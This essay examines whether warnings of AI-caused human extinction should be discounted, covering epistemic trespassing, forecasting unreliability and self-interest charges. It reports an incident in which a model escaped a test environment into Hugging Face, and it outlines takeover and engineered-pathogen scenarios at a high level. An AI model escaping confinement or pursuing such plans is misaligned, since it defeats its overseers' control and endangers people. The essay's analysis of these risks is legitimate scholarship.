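# Should expert warnings of AI catastrophe be discounted when the experts sound grandiose?

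## The warnings, and what makes them sound grandiose

Some AI researchers had warned for years that artificial intelligence could kill everyone. In September 2026 the claim reached a mass audience, along with an argument about the people making it. Many listeners found the warnings grandiose: too large, too sure, too self-important, or too vague about how the harm would happen. Whether that impression is a reason to believe the warnings less depends on what strikes the listener as grandiose and on what counts as believing them less. Researchers call the outcome at issue existential catastrophe, which covers both human extinction and a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

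On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), and had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from masses of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His most repeated line was that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He based this claim about his colleagues' beliefs on what he had heard them say. In the thread, reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding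 words for the press but admit to fear in private. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems behave as humans intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He said that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*, he also wrote that the immediate risk from current models is low and that he worries about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start to build better AI systems.

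People in the field call a figure like Hubinger's a P(doom), a person's own stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that researchers routinely share such numbers.

On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, responded, "Wow... oh my God."

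According to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, Mesazhi's Albanian account of a BBC report, the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and who doubted the extinction scenario. Some of them answered the week's warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models must come to pursue goals that end in human deaths. A few interviews can't establish what the whole industry thinks, and laughter is hard to interpret. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and founded a safety research company in 2026, said people joked partly because they had discussed the idea for many years. He said nobody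 in the labs had suddenly become convinced the week before that AI would kill everyone.

The record supports his claim about the idea's age. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement asking that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned a year later amid disputes over safety (Fortune, 2026). Current and former employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, then published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".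 The letter, reprinted in Going Concern's *The Internet Is Rife with AI Buffoonery This Week*, listed human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI systems. In July 2026 lab employees signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories, and Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* gave the number as more than 1,300.

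### Four things that "grandiose" can mean

The warnings sound grandiose most obviously because of the size of their claims. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote, and he predicted systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". A writer at Gizmodo compared his best-known line to a campfire ghost story. But someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can't state that belief accurately in softer words. A listener may well think that claims of this size start out improbable, and most have so far turned out false. Someone who has already allowed for that has no reason to discount the claim again because it sounds enormous.

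Confidence is a separate matter, and numbers make it harder to judge. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones scoffed at the ten per cent figure on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug, writing, "We all love a nice round number." But someone who puts the chance of extinction this decade at a little over ten per cent still expects humanity to survive it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a far more certain claim in its title without using a number.

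The better complaint is that the figures have no method behind them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said Hinton's estimate was based on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Hinton answered him in an October interview with the *Guardian*, which the Chinese outlet DoNews summarised in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He said he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car that had a one-in-ten chance of rolling over. Hinton thereby conceded most of Huang's point about method. His figure had also shifted. He now gave 10 to 20 per cent over the next few decades, whereas *Newsnight* had asked him about one decade. Numbers that shift like this show how alarmed someone is, and it would be a mistake to read them as measurements.

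Some critics object to the importance that the warnings give to the people who issue them. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that lab leaders and many of their employees "see themselves as prophets attempting to usher in a new Messianic age". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the magazine *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated "the myth of super-smart men" and come to believe it, so that AI seems dangerous precisely because it is the work of their special genius. Coxon attributed a similar belief to Anthropic's staff: "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". But he was attacking that belief, which he called a "hubristic gamble". Hinton has likewise said that Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel regard themselves as supermen who ought to run society. So people who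 warn of extinction make this charge as well as face it. The charge also fits Coxon poorly, since Ball's complaint about him is nearly the opposite. Ball finds it odd that "a junior researcher" could set off such a panic.

Warnings can also sound grandiose when they are vague about how the catastrophe would happen. When Derbyshire asked Hinton how AI could kill everyone, he first said there were so many ways that "I don't think it's worth speculating", according to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). When she asked again, he offered mass manipulation through talk, engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Coxon told the broadcaster Andrew Marr that a disaster in the next three years would most likely involve a biological weapon or a novel virus, but also said that a sufficiently smart intelligence is "intrinsically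 scary, irrespective of the precise scenario", according to LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, one reader who put a question to a newspaper's panel found the whole thing "too wooly to really take seriously".

The reader has a point, although both men did name weapons when asked. They did not explain how the systems of 2026 would lead to one that is able and inclined to use such a weapon against everybody. Giving details also exposes a speaker to rebuttal, because critics can check details but cannot check a phrase like "so many ways". For example, a journalist on the same panel replied that the obstacle to biological attacks has been logistics more than the invention of new germs, and cited the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which sprayed botulism and anthrax around central Tokyo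 and failed to kill large numbers of people.

### Three things that "discounting" can mean

To discount a warning is to give it less weight than it would otherwise get. A listener can believe the claim less. They can also trust the speaker less, which lowers the value of the speaker's other reports too. Or they can believe the claim and trust the speaker as much as before, but give the danger lower priority than others that seem nearer or easier to deal with.

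According to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Huang thought Coxon brave but doubted his forecasts, and said it was irresponsible to predict armageddon. A columnist also doubted the forecast without doubting Coxon in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, giving him the benefit of the doubt because extreme worry "is not a sign of being wrong", but denying that a language model can decide to do anything at all.

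Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but still hold that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* says that AI "could well destroy humanity" but "just needs to get in line", which captures the mood of people who already live with nuclear weapons and rising seas.

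Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows why the distinction matters in practice. His ten per cent is a forecast, and a listener who decides that nobody can make such a forecast can set it aside without thinking any worse of him. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is a report on the work he leads, so a listener who doubts it has to doubt either his honesty or his knowledge of his own job. If his manner seems overblown, that is not necessarily a reason to discount both statements, or to discount them equally.

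### Who is speaking

The press tends to call all of these people experts, though their vantage points differ considerably. Some are lab employees, who see the work from inside. Besides Coxon and Hubinger, they include Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". By 10 September, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had gathered warnings from nine AI experts. People who speak up in such a week are not a representative sample of their profession, and the BBC's doubters came from the same few companies.

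Executives have more power over the technology than anyone else who warns about it. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement, and Amodei said in September 2026 that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, the television journalist Kennedy called him "Doomer Dario" and told the new investors that they had no excuse for not knowing (*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, 2026). Such executives warn of catastrophe while they spend hundreds of billions to speed the technology up, so critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts it. Huang, also an executive, rejects the forecasts.

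Academics are just as divided. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, answered the 2023 statement by likening "AI bros" to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices. In 2026 she lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks they could do enormous harm without superintelligence.

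Campaigners include Yudkowsky and Soares and the safety nonprofits that spread Coxon's posts. Some of those nonprofits' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through giving and other means. Pull the Plug also campaigns against AI, and published Jones's attack on the extinction claim. The outside critics, such as Jones and Ball, are mostly writers who don't build AI or study it for a living. They direct much of their anger at journalists who repeat the numbers without asking for evidence.

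### Four positions

On whether a listener should discount the warnings, the argument has settled into four positions.

1. Building AI systems does not make anyone an expert on human extinction, so those who pronounce on it with an expert's confidence are speaking outside their field and deserve no special belief.
2. The people who raise the alarm stand to gain from it, in money, influence or standing, and listeners should mark down what they say accordingly.
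3. The possible loss is so great that even a modest chance of it calls for action, and the tone of the messenger is a poor reason to look away.
4. A warning is a bundle of separate statements, some of which the speaker is well placed to make and some not, and only the latter deserve a discount.

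## The argument that building AI does not qualify anyone to predict extinction

Critics who say the experts are speaking outside their field mostly accept that they are sincere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that Coxon and Hubinger seemed to be acting in good faith, but he complained that journalists treated them as authorities without finding out what they knew. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he cited a recent case in which a model at OpenAI got out of a test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball wrote that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at ten per cent, either.

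Ball criticizes optimists as well as pessimists. He writes that Hinton's Nobel Prize impresses politicians, but that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness leave cognitive scientists "with their heads in their hands". Drug developers, he says, are just as unhappy when Demis Hassabis, also a laureate, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. The column's subheading contains a bolder claim, that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more".

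Josh Marshall, who edits the American political site Talking Points Memo, objects that most insiders who fear doom have "very, very little domain knowledge" of the areas where they imagine the extinction event starting. He compares their habit of trading odds to Silicon Valley investors funding ten fantastical business plans in the hope that one succeeds. He still allows that extinction may be a very real risk.

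Marshall took the point about domain knowledge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon can report what people at the two companies think, but sees less reason to believe those people have broad knowledge of how the world works. He argues that their scenarios amount to a war between humans and machines, and that they seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works". Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to every human's death. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from that world do so with sophistication. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, but finds its account of extinction weak.

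Emily Bender's complaint about how news coverage constructs expertise concerns an earlier step, choosing whom to ask. Ball says the prevailing assumption is that the people who make the technology "surely" know best. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, bioethics professor Nancy Jecker objects to the same assumption. She says tech workers "lack formal training in ethics", so they can explain the choices to be made within AI but should not lead public debate about ethics.

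Put together, these objections amount to an argument with three premises.

1. Judging how likely AI is to end humanity takes knowledge of biology, weapons, security and institutions.
2. AI researchers lack that knowledge.
3. Outside their own field, their word counts for no more than a layperson's.

If all this is true, a listener should treat Hubinger's ten per cent like a stranger's guess. Jecker's point is partly separate, because training in ethics helps people decide whether a risk is acceptable but does little to help them estimate its size. Coxon's charge that the labs are "gambling with our lives" combines a forecast with a moral judgement, and Jecker's objection applies to the judgement.

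### Questions that belong to several fields

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) names the general fault that the critics describe. Epistemic trespassers are competent to judge matters in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud.

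According to Ballantyne, experts have enough relevant evidence to answer their field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He calls questions hybridized when they require evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, among others.

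Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, meaning that it requires evidence from several fields. This helps the critics, because an AI researcher who answers it alone is missing evidence, but so is a virologist or an expert on weapons or institutions who answers it alone. The critics are right that the question requires the knowledge they list, but their list leaves out AI, the one subject the warners know.

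Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field have reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. They might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. He thinks these defences are rarely available. Trespassers can instead learn the other field, or keep to a narrower question that their own field can answer. They can also make their claims conditional, saying only what would follow if experts in the other field established some further fact. Finally, he suggests that people "never trespass alone" and that they test their answers on colleagues from the other fields.

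Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions beyond their competence, but not to their investigating those questions. Hinton partly met Ballantyne's demand when he admitted on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

### The case of an engineered pathogen

Coxon and Hinton both mentioned a novel virus when interviewers pressed them for a mechanism, so it is fair to ask how much of that scenario an AI researcher is qualified to judge. The scenario would require several events to happen in sequence.

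| Step | Does knowledge of AI inform it? | Who else would have to judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become able to design a pathogen far worse than natural ones | Partly: AI researchers can measure what models do and how fast they improve | Biologists, who can tell a workable design from one that only looks right |
| A system pursues such a plan against its makers' wishes, or helps a person who does | Largely: alignment and safeguards are part of AI research | Security specialists, on how attackers get round safeguards |
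| The system or its helpers obtain materials and make the pathogen | Very little | Laboratory biologists and experts on biological weapons |
| The pathogen spreads worldwide before anyone can contain it | No | Epidemiologists and public health officials |
| It kills everyone, or leaves too few people to recover | No | Epidemiologists, demographers and students of past collapses |

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an AI researcher can justify a chance of one in two for the first two steps together. If the remaining steps together also have a chance of one in two, the probability of extinction by this route is one in four. If they have a chance of one in 10,000, it is one in 20,000. Knowledge of AI sets an upper limit on the total, in this case one in two, but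 is almost no help in estimating how far below that limit the true figure lies.

The ceiling gives some sceptics an advantage. If Newport's doubts about agents built on language models are sound, he can reject the scenarios in which such agents become superintelligent without knowing any biology. But someone who expects superintelligence and says people would survive it needs as much knowledge of biology as Coxon does.

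Coxon gave a short form of the warners' answer when he said that a sufficiently smart intelligence is frightening whatever the scenario. A novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to name the winning moves, and humans might likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing which virus it would use. If that is right, the later steps become close to certain once the earlier ones have happened, and AI researchers know most of what matters. But a chess champion starts with a full set of pieces, whereas a system that sets out to make a virus needs laboratory work, materials and time. Whether intelligence can make up for a shortage of these is partly a question for biologists. Aum Shinrikyo's failure in Tokyo is only weak evidence, since a machine might plan far better than the sect did.

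Scholars of extinction have the reverse problem, because AI is outside their field. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, lists three routes by which AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. AI could make warfare more destructive, it could speed up fields such as bioscience faster than people can understand or govern them, or people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do. The review cites the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for this list, and Stuart Russell, also an AI researcher, for the difficulty of alignment. It therefore draws on the people whom Ball and Marshall tell their readers not to treat as experts on extinction.

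### What AI researchers know outside their field

Marcus and Marshall infer a gap in AI researchers' knowledge of biology and war from what the warners have said in public, not from a survey. The inference is reasonable for Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It would be less reasonable for someone who had followed Ballantyne's advice and worked through the later steps with specialists. A listener can ask a warner whether they have done this.

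Security is the hardest of the four subjects to separate from AI. Coxon took the Hugging Face episode as a sign of where AI is heading. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, took it mainly as a lapse by the company. Engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Choosing between these readings requires knowing both how models behave and how competent engineers confine them.

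Specialists can be better judges than laypeople even outside their own field. Ballantyne reports an experiment by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg, who gave high school students and professional historians a set of fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington and asked them to explain what had happened. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students because they knew how to weigh a witness's intentions. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed in *Advocacy* similarly suggested that scientific training might let them speak about neighbouring fields well above a layperson's level, though below a specialist's.

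The advantage shrinks as the new subject becomes less like the old one, and researchers who study such transfer often doubt that skills carry over between very different subjects. Sometimes a skill carries over and does harm. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. Marshall suspects that AI researchers, who handle probabilities every day, may similarly give one when asked, even if the question lacks the information needed to work it out. A machine-learning researcher is probably a better judge of computer security than most laypeople, but there is little reason to expect that researcher to be a better judge of epidemics.

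In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that people can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised. They say a good trespasser needs relevant skills and evidence, and also a well-developed sense of how to defer and to whom, which means taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. If Marcus is right that the warners ignore how wars work, they fail this last condition.

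David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, believes that people closer to the technology see more of what is coming. His claim is plausible for the first two rows of the table, since lab employees work with systems before the public does, but it has no obvious bearing on the other three. Coxon's CNN answer does not support his claim either, because Coxon relied on an incident that was already in the news. Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and past predictions, such as Hinton's about radiology, provide evidence on whether closeness to AI makes people better forecasters.

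Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, applies the critics' argument to AI developers who dismiss the risk, saying that they are not experts in AI safety. His reasoning is the same as Marshall's and about as strong. Someone can make a model faster or more accurate without studying how it might come to resist control, so a developer's confidence that control will be easy deserves no automatic respect. But safety researchers have an advantage only on the steps they study, and Yampolskiy's argument does not give Hubinger expertise in epidemiology.

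Calling someone an epistemic trespasser also assumes that the question belongs to another field's experts. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith asks who gets to decide who is a trespasser, and doubts Ballantyne's suggestion that Richard Dawkins was one when he wrote about religion. Smith's question is harder to answer for extinction, because no profession has ever both had the job of predicting it and been able to check its predictions.

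Readers who apply the test face a problem too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that someone who can assess claims about how viruses evolve typically can't assess whether lockdowns do more good than harm. It also argues that laypeople who try to judge between experts commit something close to trespassing. Marshall partly admits this when he endorses Marcus's point while noting that he lacks Marcus's knowledge.

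### Whether anyone has a basis for the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody, whatever their field, has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. This objection would still apply to an AI researcher who retrained as a virologist, though most of the others would not. To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can appeal to past frequencies, a theory or judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three in this case.

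Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of accidents among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a reference class. People have proposed several for AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from these whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far are no better as a guide. titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the result would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

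With a good theory, scientists can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would cause global agriculture to collapse. No comparable theory exists for AI, whose dangers depend on technical progress and on how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption much less reliable than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people could control such AI.

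The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster who can't explain a number might still point to a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on other subjects means much here. Few people would start preparing for aliens to land within a year because the person predicting it had a fine record of calling elections.

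They add a mathematical reason why a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. Imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, but says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. Their methods differ only for the rarest hundredth of events, and by at most one percentage point. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will state, the average gap between their scores is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier rule, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the gap is of the order of ε³. Random variation in the scores hides gaps this small until the number of forecasts reaches roughly 1/ε⁴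 under the logarithmic rule or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule. When ε is 1 per cent, those numbers are a hundred million and a trillion.

The calculation is right about total scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the bias "empirically undetectable". Someone who looked only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 per cent would find that about half as many happened as the forecasts implied. Around a thousand such events would be enough to show the bias, and about a hundred would be enough for a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent. No amount of checking can settle whether accuracy about ordinary rare events carries over to extinction, a point Narayanan and Kapoor already make with their alien example.

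Ball's bolder claim requires AI researchers to be biased, because ignorance of biology alone would make their forecasts only as good as a layperson's, not worse. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest how such a bias could arise. The belief that AI can change the world draws people into the field, where colleagues constantly reinforce it, and in the AI safety community a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. It is reasonable to suspect that this might inflate insiders' estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure by how much. They also set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, which they find less persuasive.

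Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is also narrower than the essay's title may suggest. They don't object in principle to forecasting existential risk, and they accept that private decision-makers may find it useful. They oppose using it to justify costly public policy. They put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI, because a state should be able to explain to its citizens why it limits their freedom. That is a rule for making policy, and a listener can't use it to decide what to believe. A commenter on the essay asked whether the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it.

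Other confident sceptics have the same problem. Marcus tells the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that he needn't worry about extinction by 2030, but a cognitive scientist is no more an expert on how humans would fare in a war with machines than a pretraining researcher is. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. This is a useful contribution from outside AI to the question of whether a clever machine could skip laboratory work, but it doesn't make him an authority on how fast AI will improve. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses him of finding further progress implausible at every stage since 2019.

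In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offers a way to discount both sides consistently. He accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but thinks that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Only one star is certain, so the degree of belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, based on the sides they have seen. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, which Lohn thinks makes up most of the uncertainty about AI.

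Lohn describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. If an expert's figures are 0.2, 0.8 and 0, an analyst who considers that expert only 30 per cent reliable multiplies the two certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. The plausibility of catastrophe, which on Lohn's definition is the certainty of catastrophe plus ignorance, rises from 0.2 to 0.76, because the discount removes most of the evidence against catastrophe as well as most of the evidence for it. The same discount applied to a sceptic who is certain that nothing will happen gives 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

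## The argument that the warnings serve the speakers' interests

A listener could grant that AI researchers know enough to judge the danger and still distrust them because they gain from raising the alarm. Critics disagree about what the gain is. Some say the warnings help sell AI products by making them seem powerful. Others say that alarm about the future protects companies from rules on the harm they do today, or that the warnings flatter the people who give them. These charges require different evidence, and a speaker could be guilty of only one.

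### What the speakers stand to gain

The most familiar version of this argument is that the warnings help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies this valuable have to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race, since customers will assume it can also handle their email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the alarm of Coxon and Amodei is part of the pitch, "intentional or not". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. *The Doomsday Moat*, by Notes from the Circus, makes the most elaborate case, arguing that the industry can't deliver the returns it promised and has therefore made extinction part of its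 pitch. Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, thinks such talk also promotes the companies, because people who see a technology as almost supernaturally dangerous feel outmatched and conclude that only its makers can protect them.

The prospect of sales counts against a warning only if it influences what the speaker says. Serazio therefore weakens his argument, perhaps more than he realises, with the phrase "intentional or not". Coxon's posts may well have made OpenAI and Anthropic look powerful, but if he didn't intend that effect, it can't have shaped what he wrote.

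In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), Lovely tested the idea by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. If warning of extinction served their interests, they should have been doing it. Instead, the typical chief executive said that AI would do overwhelming good and that its risks weren't so bad. Their companies prospered anyway, and Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. This is good evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but it is less relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders do talk about extinction.

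The complaint about distraction concerns regulators more than customers. A *Nature* editorial, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The editorial also objected that executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leave out other communities. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

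Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model's release only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo reads this as permission to harm 50 people at a time. That is unfair, because harms below the bill's threshold can still be illegal under other laws. But a bill focused on catastrophe does leave copyright, water use and lost jobs to others. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complains that the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares contains little about harms to the public. That is harder to hold against Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors.

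*Nature*'s editors feared that talk of doom would bring too little regulation, but David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using it to bring too much. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), Sacks said the company was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have catalogued 27 ways in which big AI companies shape their own rules, and the list includes both hyping the dangers and pushing for self-regulation, according to *The Black Box Problem* (Fat Tail Daily, 2026).

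The two charges are compatible, because a company could want strict rules on future systems and loose ones on present products. But evidence for them should come from what the company lobbies for, and the draft bill is a better guide to that than anything Amodei has said about extinction. Experiments can test the separate question of whether audiences forget about present harms when they hear about extinction.

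The charge of self-importance, which Ball made when he wrote of "the myth of super-smart men", has less to do with money. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, he calls the extinction scenarios "sci-fi" that entices "a certain childish style of thinking", and says they help the labs recruit. Richard Seymour makes a fuller case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who used it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". On Seymour's reading, insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their own work matters more than anything else, and the danger even gives them a reason to continue, since worse people will build the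 technology if conscientious people don't.

Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. This doesn't weaken his accusation of self-importance, because a wish to matter influences what people believe. A wish for sales influences what they say, so proof that a speaker is sincere answers most of the accusation that the warnings are meant to increase sales.

### How an interest weakens testimony

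A statement is evidence for a claim if the speaker would be more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the speaker would be equally likely to make the statement either way, the ratio is one and the statement is not evidence for the claim.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a one in ten chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested observer would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent if it were not. The observer is 8 times as likely to warn if the danger is real, so a warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, or a chance of about 47 per cent. An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it were not. The executive is only 1.5 times as likely to warn if the danger is real, so a warning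 raises the chance to only about 14 per cent. If the executive would warn 90 per cent of the time in either case, the warning leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

It doesn't fall below 10 per cent, however, because a motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger but can't make it evidence of safety. People have overcorrected if they become more confident that nothing will happen after hearing someone with a stake in the matter predict extinction.

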